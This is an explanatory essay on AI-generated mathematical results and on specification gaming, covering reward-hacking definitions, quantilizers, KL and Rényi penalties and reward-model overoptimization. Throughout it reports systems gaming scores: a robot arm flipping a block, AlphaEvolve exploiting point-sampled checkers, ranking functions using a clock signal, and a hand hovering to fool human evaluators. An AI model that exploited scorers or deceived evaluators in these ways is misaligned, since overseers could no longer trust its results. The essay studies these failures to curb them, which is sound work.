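On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements, which AlphaEvolve was not designed to do.

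OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the model searched within its own reasoning, without a population of competing programs. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

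The most celebrated paper rules out zeros of the zeta function with a real part above 7/8, where earlier work had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports. Yet Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Georgiev and colleagues had said that AlphaEvolve was good at finding the right combination of standard ideas. If a combination can be worth a Fields Medal, the line between combining ideas and having a deep new one is hard to draw. (Alpöge's proof has since given a stronger result for the zeta function itself.)

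### What has been verified

About 42% of the main results in the October papers have Lean proofs, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The 7/8 result has a Lean proof, and its formal statement is nine lines long, which makes it easy to compare with the claim. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection as a whole matched the original problems.

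Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Engadget says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but the group says in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* that its involvement was not a validation.

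A Lean proof can also be sound without matching the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the written proof didn't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

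On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture for ordinary space in every dimension, which is a different problem from the finite version above. The second is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain puzzles. Both proofs are public, and Inc. Russia reports that the experts checking the second include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. The third claim concerns the foundations of quantum physics. Its 1,147-page proof was still private in early November, so outsiders couldn't check it.

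Formal checking has improved quickly. In 2025, AlphaProof could formalize only the simplest of the Kakeya proofs. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company said the same work took 30 hours. Almost any written mathematical argument may therefore soon have an automatic scorer.

Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving, however, and people may no longer be choosing all the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of the questions in the October release so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model posed those problems itself, in which case it supplied part of the specification too. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

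## How this differs from specification gaming

An automatic scorer can give full marks to a result nobody wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to learn to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. Instead of stacking the blocks, which takes a careful grasp and release, the arm learned to flip the red block over. This earned the reward because the bottom face was now on top, one block's height above the table.

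The flip is a standard case of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of this by April 2020. In another example, a boat in a racing game kept circling to hit the same green blocks for points and never finished the race.

Nobody had foreseen Move 37 either. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played it in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move proved pivotal, and AlphaGo's designers were delighted. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the specification was correct. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. The height of a block's bottom face, by contrast, is only a proxy for whether the block has been stacked.

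They place such solutions on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell the wanted ones from the unwanted ones. The behaviour and the score aren't enough to separate them, because the flip and Move 37 were both surprising and scored well. The answer can also depend on the designer's purpose. The flip is a failure if the designer wants a stack of blocks, but a good sign if the designer only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find new ways to raise a score.

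### The Lego task done twice

The source of the unstated features separates the two practices fairly well. Suppose a laboratory has recorded 1,000 people handling the two blocks.

| Final position of the red block | Height of bottom face, in blocks | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | 600 |
| Upright on the blue block | 1 | 390 |
| Upside down on the table | 1 | 9 |
| Upside down on the blue block | 2 | 1 |

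A generative model trained on these recordings gets the specification "the bottom face is at least one block high". It draws everything else, including which way up the block is and what it stands on, from

p(unstated features | stated features)

Of the 400 recordings that meet the specification, 390 show an ordinary stack, so the model stacks the block properly 97.5% of the time. It seldom turns the block over because people seldom do, and nothing in the model marks an upright block as better.

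An optimizer chooses the unstated features that give the highest score:

best unstated features = argmax R(stated features, unstated features)

where R is the reward. Here the best choice is the last row, an upside-down block on top of the blue one, which only one person in 1,000 produced. A weaker optimizer might never get that far. If early attempts to stack the block succeed 20% of the time and attempts to flip it succeed 90% of the time, flipping earns 0.9 on average and stacking earns 0.2, so training favours the flip. An even weaker one might find neither. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm can stay closer to the intended outcome simply because it misses the clever exploit, so specifications have to improve as algorithms do.

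The tilted distribution described earlier, which multiplies the base distribution by exp(r/β), lies between drawing from the model and optimizing the score. With height as the reward and β = 1, the ordinary stack is the most common result, at 63%. With β = 0.1, the upside-down stack makes up 98% of results. Drawing and optimizing therefore differ in degree, and a designer can move from one towards the other by changing only β.

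### What happens to features that a score omits

Russell (2014) observes in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. But an optimizer doesn't push every unstated feature to an extreme. The height of the bottom face doesn't depend on the block's colour, so an optimizer would have no reason to change the colour even if it could.

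The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes the remark and argues that it is likely to hold when maximizing the scored variables takes them to values that would not occur naturally. It may not hold if those variables only need to reach plausible values. For example, asking for the strongest possible chair could produce an uncomfortable one, while asking for a chair that holds 100 kg probably wouldn't.

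*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the attributes left out of a system's score must get worse. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The system's score depends on only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limited user attention and page space. The designers score only revenue and engagement quality, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero for each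 attribute.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimizer improves the site, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. A designer who checked halfway would see both the score and true utility rising. After that, the score keeps rising while true utility falls below its starting level. In the paper's own simulation, utility also rises, levels off and then drops, whichever two attributes the designers choose to score.

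Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at some final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends at its lowest possible value. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed space to raise revenue, and get a higher score, so it couldn't have finished. They add that this isn't necessarily bad, since the site loses little if the lowest possible diversity is still tolerable.

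A further theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. If an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete score will eventually bring utility to or below any given level. This is true exactly when, for each level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. The condition means that nobody can keep utility up indefinitely by trading ever more of one attribute for ever less of another. Where such trades are possible, some incomplete scores do no lasting harm.

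These results depend on a shared budget, which many real designs have. A chair's weight and cost are limited, so optimizing only for strength will tend to take material from the armrests. The Lego flip doesn't depend on such a tradeoff, because turning the block over raises the score directly. A model that imitated the front pages of good human editors would have neither problem. It would include about as much variety as editors usually do, even if nobody mentioned variety, but it would have no particular tendency to find the better balance in the second row of the table.

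### Two formal definitions

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call specification gaming reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Let J₁ use the proxy and J₂ the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

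J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom can create or break ties, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the attic is worth one point and the other two rooms together are worth two. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy rewards.

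Even this modest safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom scores the first robot higher (0.5 to 0), but the second robot has the higher true reward (1 to 0.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite list of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

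Nearly every scoring program is therefore hackable in this sense, including those that have produced excellent results. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because a proxy counts as hackable even if the only problem is some complicated behaviour with a low score and a high true reward that an optimizer is unlikely to find. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change by accident while it learns. They stress that a hackable proxy makes harm possible but far from guaranteed.

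Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer could have used instead. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes scores that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, does worse than the base policy by the true reward R:

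J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The Lego recordings can serve as the base policy, with a true reward of 1 for an upright block on the blue one and 0 for anything else. People average a true reward of 0.39, and across their attempts the height of the block's bottom face has a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward. A designer who looked only at these recordings would think height an excellent proxy. But a policy that maximizes height gets a true reward of 0, which is below 0.39, so it is hacking. Move 37 is not hacking, because AlphaGo did no worse than ordinary play at winning, the only measure that mattered.

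Laidlaw and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a simulated highway. Average speed is a sensible proxy for journey time, since faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. But the optimized cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. By total commuting time, the result was about 25 times as bad as the base policy, which imitated human drivers.

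The same pattern appeared in their four other environments, which included a simulated pandemic and a language model trained on a reward model. This is reasonable evidence that the definition covers standard cases of hacking. But most of these cases were already well-known examples, so they don't test whether the definition would wrongly include solutions that people welcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has since adopted the definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

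Whether a behavior counts as hacking depends heavily on the choice of base policy. An untrained arm that never stacks anything earns zero true reward, so the flip is no worse by comparison and does not count as hacking. A system that cheats on a tenth of its tasks and does the rest very well may also earn more true reward than the base policy, in which case it would not count either. Both definitions take the true reward as given, so neither provides the objective test that Krakovna and colleagues said was missing. They do make the question more precise for someone who already knows what the designer wanted.

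### Discovery and cheating in one search

AlphaEvolve has produced both specification gaming and welcome novelty. It found the new Kakeya constructions by changing features the specification left open in whatever way improved the score. Mathematicians welcomed these constructions because the score measured the size of the set, and they wanted only a small set with a line in every direction. An optimizer can therefore produce welcome novelty when the score omits nothing important.

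The same system also exploited its scorers. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and mention two sources. One was a scorer that checked a condition only at separate points instead of across the whole function. As an invented example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, although it is negative everywhere else in that range. The other source was unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the set-up.

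A language model that writes a single program would rarely produce such an exploit, but a search over many programs is much more likely to find one. If one proposal in 1,000 contains an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, 3,000 proposals have a 95% chance of including at least one, which the search then keeps and builds on. Although the model proposes programs from a learned distribution, the score increasingly determines the features of those that survive.

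Some results fall in the middle of the spectrum. When the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper and asked it to reproduce a complicated Nikodym construction, it succeeded after a few hundred rounds and improved slightly on the construction, using small tricks that happen to work well for small primes. These tricks would please someone who needs small sets for small primes, but a person looking for a general construction would probably ignore them.

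*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) documents the problem in more detail. The paper is about singularities, points where a geometric shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove them by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank that keeps falling until the singularity is gone. In some settings nobody knows such a function, so Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for one in a simplified simulation.

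In the first few runs, the functions exploited signals that tracked the passage of time. One was the running count of exceptional divisors, the pieces of geometry that blow-ups add. A function that subtracts one for each new piece would fall steadily whether or not the singularity was getting simpler. Bérczi therefore restricted the functions to a fixed list of features of the current state and checked that the same input always gave the same output.

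Yet the functions that later succeeded used some of this history in a controlled form. They included features that measure how much exceptional geometry has accumulated at the current point, and in one function a component of the rank falls as that total rises. Although this resembles the clock, mathematicians use similar information in the setting where they have solved the problem, and Bérczi treats it as a legitimate part of the current state. The standards of the field distinguished an exploit from a good idea, and a person had to write that distinction into the scorer before it could be enforced.

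The search then found a function with a perfect score on all 71 test singularities. The best rank so far had to improve at least once in every five steps. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, soon found an equation outside the test set for which the function went five steps without improving the rank. Bérczi added this case and others to make 100 tests, and about four hours later AlphaEvolve had a new function that passed them all. That this function works in general is still a conjecture.

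Calling the 71-case function a cheat would be harsh, since it used only the permitted features and Bérczi had deliberately chosen a narrow family of singularities. But it shows that a perfect score can mean little when the tests cover only part of the goal. Bérczi added harder cases whenever a function passed too easily and plotted how the ranks changed over time, which helped reveal when an apparently perfect score came from weak tests or a faulty scorer.

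### Examples that contain the cheating

The difference between sampling and optimizing looks less reassuring when the training examples are bad. A generative model makes features the specification leaves out resemble its training data, which may include examples from people who gamed a specification. If the laboratory had paid its volunteers by the height of the block's bottom face, many would have flipped the block, and a model trained on the recordings would flip it too. The model would satisfy the literal specification and miss the intended outcome without optimizing anything when it generates.

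A specification that mentions the score makes gaming more likely. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 programs written for a set of exercises. Of the 950 honest programs, 60 pass every test. The other 50 cheat by containing the expected answers, and 40 of those pass every test. A model trained on this collection would cheat 5% of the time when asked for "a program", but 40% of the time when asked for "a program that passes every test", because 40 of the 100 programs that pass are cheats. The model is still only drawing from p(unstated | stated), but asking for a perfect score makes it more likely to draw programs by people who optimized hardest for the score. Asking for exceptionally high scores, as some of the methods described earlier do, carries this risk.

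A model can reproduce bias in its data without cheating. The image generators that made nearly every table wooden were copying a skew in their training images, and a model could pick up a skew in who appears as a surgeon in the same way. Most people would hesitate to call that gaming, since no score rewards it. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues also excludes it, though for a slightly unsatisfying reason. If the base policy is already biased or already cheats, a faithful copy does no worse than the base policy, so it can't be hacking.

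Specification gaming seems best treated as a description of results, which can come from either drawing or optimizing. Optimization searches for exploits, and gets better at finding them as it gets stronger. Drawing reproduces exploits already in the data, at about the rate at which they occur among examples that fit the request. Cleaning the data can therefore reduce the exploits that drawing produces, but it does much less to stop an optimizer that can find others.

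### Intentions that form later

Specification gaming also requires an intended outcome that the model fails to achieve, and people who deliberately leave the outcome open may not have one. A gardener who asks for "something unexpected to sit on" has not decided whether a seat that hangs from the wall is acceptable. If the model proposes one, there may be no fact about whether it meets the gardener's intention until the gardener reacts to it. The same applies to an artist who distorts a trained network and keeps the pictures they like.

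The Lego case partly resembles the hanging seat, because its designers probably never explicitly intended the block to stay upright. Krakovna and colleagues say that many of the false assumptions behind a specification are details that "simply never occurred to the designer". The flip is a clear failure because anyone who wanted a stack would reject it on sight, whereas nobody could predict the reaction to the hanging seat with much confidence. On this view, whether an output counts as a failure depends in both cases on whether people later endorse it, and the cases differ in how easily one could have guessed that beforehand.

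Most open requests also include some firm but unstated requirements. The gardener may have no view about hanging seats but doesn't want one that lets people fall. A generator trained only on sound chairs will usually meet these requirements in familiar designs. The examples give less guidance for unfamiliar designs, so somebody has to test those seats.

Later approval is an imperfect test, though. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, human evaluators rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved, but they would have withdrawn their approval if they had seen the scene from the side. Approval is better evidence when people know how a result was produced and have been able to inspect it.

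A system that acts in the world may also change what people approve of. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could give them useful directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Users might be satisfied either way, so asking them afterwards would not reveal which it had done. This problem is especially awkward when people start without a settled preference, because there is no earlier wish to compare with the later one. A gardener who comes to like hanging seats after seeing several good ones has discovered a taste, but perhaps not if the liking came about because the system stopped showing anything else.

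## Keeping optimization close to the learned distribution

The robot arm flipped its red block because the score did not depend on which way up the block was. A model of people handling the same blocks seldom flips one, but it fails to make an upright stack 61% of the time. Several methods are meant to combine the benefits of optimization and imitation by using the score to choose among outputs and leaving whatever the score omits to the base distribution.

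### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling draws *n* outputs from the base distribution and keeps the highest-scoring one. For example, the base distribution could be the 1,000 recordings described earlier, and the score could be the height of the red block's bottom face.

| n | Upright stack | Upside-down block on the blue one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 85% | 0.4% |
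| 16 | 96% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 63% |

Sixteen draws nearly always include an upright stack and seldom include the one recording in which someone put one block upside down on the other. With 1,000 draws, the method usually draws that recording and selects it, and so does worse than plain imitation.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar method, the *q*-quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks all outputs by score, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of the base distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

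A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If p(x) is an output's base probability and Q(x) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q. The base probabilities in the top fraction add up to *q*, so the quantilizer divides them by *q* to make them add up to one. An output wholly inside the top fraction therefore gets Q(x) = p(x)/q, and an output outside it gets zero. One output may straddle the boundary, and it gets less than p(x)/q because only part of its probability counts.

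Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can return *x* only if *x* is among the *n* draws. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ, which is at most n · p(x).

Suppose one chair design in 10,000 collapses when someone sits on it but gets the highest score. A maximizer chooses it every time. A 1/16-quantilizer chooses it 16 times in 10,000, and best-of-16 very slightly less often, even though neither method tests whether the design is dangerous.

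The limit applies to each output separately, so the risk accumulates with use. Over 1,000 requests, the 1/16-quantilizer has an 80% chance of producing the collapsing chair at least once, compared with 9.5% for the base model. Quantilizing every step of a longer process is worse, because five steps in a row can make a particular sequence up to 16⁵, or about a million, times more likely.

### Taylor's guarantee

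The limit on probabilities leads directly to a limit on harm. Let cost(x) be the harm an output does that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

average cost under Q = Σ Q(x) · cost(x) ≤ Σ [p(x)/q] · cost(x) = (average cost under p) / q

If ordinary designs do £2 of uncounted damage on average, designs from a 0.1-quantilizer do at most £20 on average. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies whose average damage is limited in this way. It also warns that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games.

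The guarantee assumes that the base distribution does little uncounted harm on average and that the omitted features can only make things worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without the second assumption. If an omitted feature can also add up to *c* points of value, the guarantee weakens by a further c(1 − q)/q points. With *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 5, that is 45 points.

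If there is no limit on how good or bad the omitted features can be, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose half the chairs in the base distribution have a hidden benefit worth 100 points and the other half a hidden defect worth −100, so the average is zero. If the defective half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer returns only defective chairs. This is awkward for someone who leaves a request open in the hope of a pleasant surprise, because the chance of a large hidden benefit weakens the guarantee.

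Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, training them to imitate only the recorded human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Environment | Recordings | Proxy score | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
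| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

In the pinball game, the true reward was the score minus a penalty for the trapping trick. The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at *q* = 0.01. In the other two environments, they did somewhat worse than imitation. These results give quantilization modest support, especially since pinball was the one environment where Taylor's guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may partly explain the results, because the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

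### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

One objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer that can specify only a limited number of bits. In a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about one in 16 falls in the top sixteenth, from which a 1/16-quantilizer samples. One such draw usually appears early in the list, and specifying its position takes roughly log₂16 = 4 bits. A maximizer that can specify only a few bits can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer.

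The reverse also holds if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions. The best strategy that fits in *n* bits then has a base probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with *q* set to that probability does at least as well. Restricting how much a powerful AI system can output is an old safety proposal that many people find inadequate, because a short message can have large effects. If the two restrictions are equivalent, quantilizers have the same weakness.

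The equivalence is fair, but how much it matters depends on the base distribution. Four bits of optimization applied to a model that draws garden chairs produce a better chair, but applied to a model that writes programs, they can produce a program that searches through millions of candidates, as AlphaEvolve's programs did. Limiting how improbable the program can be doesn't limit that search. MIRI discusses a related worry, that a system designed to settle for a good result might build a maximizer to get one. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability, but optimizers are fairly ordinary outputs for a model trained on code.

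### When the score rises and quality falls

Designers control closeness more often through the KL divergence than through *q*. For best-of-*n*, this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 when *n* = 16.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large reward model played the part of the people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and a language model was then optimized against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed

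gold score = d · (a − b · d)

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at *d* = 2, or about 150 draws. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 draws and then checked its prediction for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and used much more KL divergence for the same gain, so a given amount of KL doesn't mean the same thing under both methods. In their set-up, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

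How large the allowance should be depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because the two distributions are close. The second holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the system can't do better than pick the best relevant one of these.

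With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, the second limit is about 8.7, and allowing more divergence than that can't raise the bound. More preference data permits more optimization, but the returns diminish very quickly. Doubling the data raises the limit only to 9.4, which allows about 4% more gain. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

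### Over-optimized pictures

The same pattern is visible in the output of image generators. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a score for whether a picture has the right objects, in the right number, colours and positions. It then measured qualities that the training did not reward.

| Training | Score used in training | Predicted human preference | Diversity |
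|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Without a KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| With a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without the penalty, the pictures satisfied the checker but became noisy, blurred and similar to one another. The penalty preserved quality and variety, but the score was 13 points lower after the same number of training steps.

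GARDO, the team's own method, tries to avoid this trade-off by applying the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also gives good pictures extra reward for differing from the rest of their group, and from time to time it replaces the base model in the penalty with the current model.

The results are good, though predicted preference ended slightly below that of the untrained model. Two of the other quality measures were reward models that GARDO also uses to choose which pictures to penalize, so they are not fully independent checks. Replacing the base model also removes any fixed limit on how far training can move the model from the original. If each of two rounds can make a picture 16 times more likely, together they can make it 256 times more likely.

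*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on another image generator. A reward for predicted human preference led to oversaturated colours, while rewards for matching the prompt led to plain scenes centred on a few objects. Every reward tested, including a combination of two, also produced distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

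Eight existing reward models mostly failed to detect the distortions. On 202 pairs of one clean and one distorted picture, they scored the clean picture higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. A new scorer, built from about 200 examples, did so 80% of the time. Adding it to the preference reward raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. But the untrained generator's realism score was only 0.36, so even the supposedly hacked models had improved on that benchmark. The distortions are real, but they don't prove that training made the pictures worse overall.

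### Why an average penalty can miss rare outputs

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of a rare output changes greatly. If training raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000, that output becomes 1,000 times likelier, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, roughly a 300th of the KL divergence from best-of-16 sampling.

Whether this matters depends on the scores that rare outputs get. If scores follow a bell curve, a one-in-a-million output is about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and making it 1,000 times likelier raises the average score by only about 0.005 standard deviations. If a faulty scorer gives that output a million points, the same change raises the average by about 1,000 points.

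*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a formal version of this. It treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. When the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the distribution can be altered to raise the average proxy score above any chosen level while keeping the KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero.

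To construct one, assign a total probability of 10/*t* to the outputs that score above *t*. These outputs contribute at least 10 points to the average score, however large *t* is. If their base probability was *t*⁻³, the KL divergence is about 0.15 for *t* = 1,000 and 0.0003 for *t* = 1,000,000. Although the average score is much higher, average true quality stays close to the base model's, provided that true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, because nearly all the outputs are unchanged.

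Light-tailed errors are safer if they are independent of true quality. If errors and quality both follow bell curves, a high score overstates an output's quality, as with the noisy chair-strength scores earlier, but selecting for a high score still helps. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous score almost certainly comes from an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove this for selection by a threshold too, so a quantilizer with a very small *q* would also end up no better than imitation. The quantilizer's limit on harm for any given *q* would still hold.

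It is a strong assumption that a scorer's errors are independent of quality. Suppose a scorer rates very good and very bad chairs exactly right but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to mediocre chairs that happen to be overrated by a large amount. Selecting for the highest scores therefore brings the average quality back to mediocre.

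The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. One model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to a bell curve. A search for text that it overrated found only strings with modest scores, and these were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would add over 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. The theorem's extreme case therefore seems unlikely for these models, although a stronger search might find worse strings. This leaves the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on true quality.

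### Penalizing large changes in probability

A different measure of distance can make large changes to rare outputs expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order above 1. At order 2 it is

D₂ = log Σ Q(x)² / p(x)

Squaring Q(x) gives much more weight to outputs that have become far likelier. As the order approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, and as the order grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio Q(x)/p(x). A quantilizer caps that ratio at 1/*q*, so it applies the strictest form of this constraint. The table shows the penalty for raising an output's probability from a base of one in a million.

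| Measure | Raised to 1 in 1,000 | Raised to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 6.9 | 9.2 |

At order 2, a short argument shows why the average score can't run away. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

gain in average score ≤ σ · √(exp(D₂) − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of scores under the base distribution. The paper proves a more general limit for scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Some such distributions are heavy-tailed, but the paper's theorem doesn't cover tails like the t⁻³ above.

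An order-2 Rényi limit also changes the shape of the best distribution. Under a KL penalty, an output's weight grows exponentially with its score, as in the tilted distribution described earlier. Under the Rényi limit, it grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and outputs below the threshold get zero weight. If the threshold is zero, a score of 10 gets ten times the weight of a score of 1, compared with about 8,100 times under exponential weighting with β = 1.

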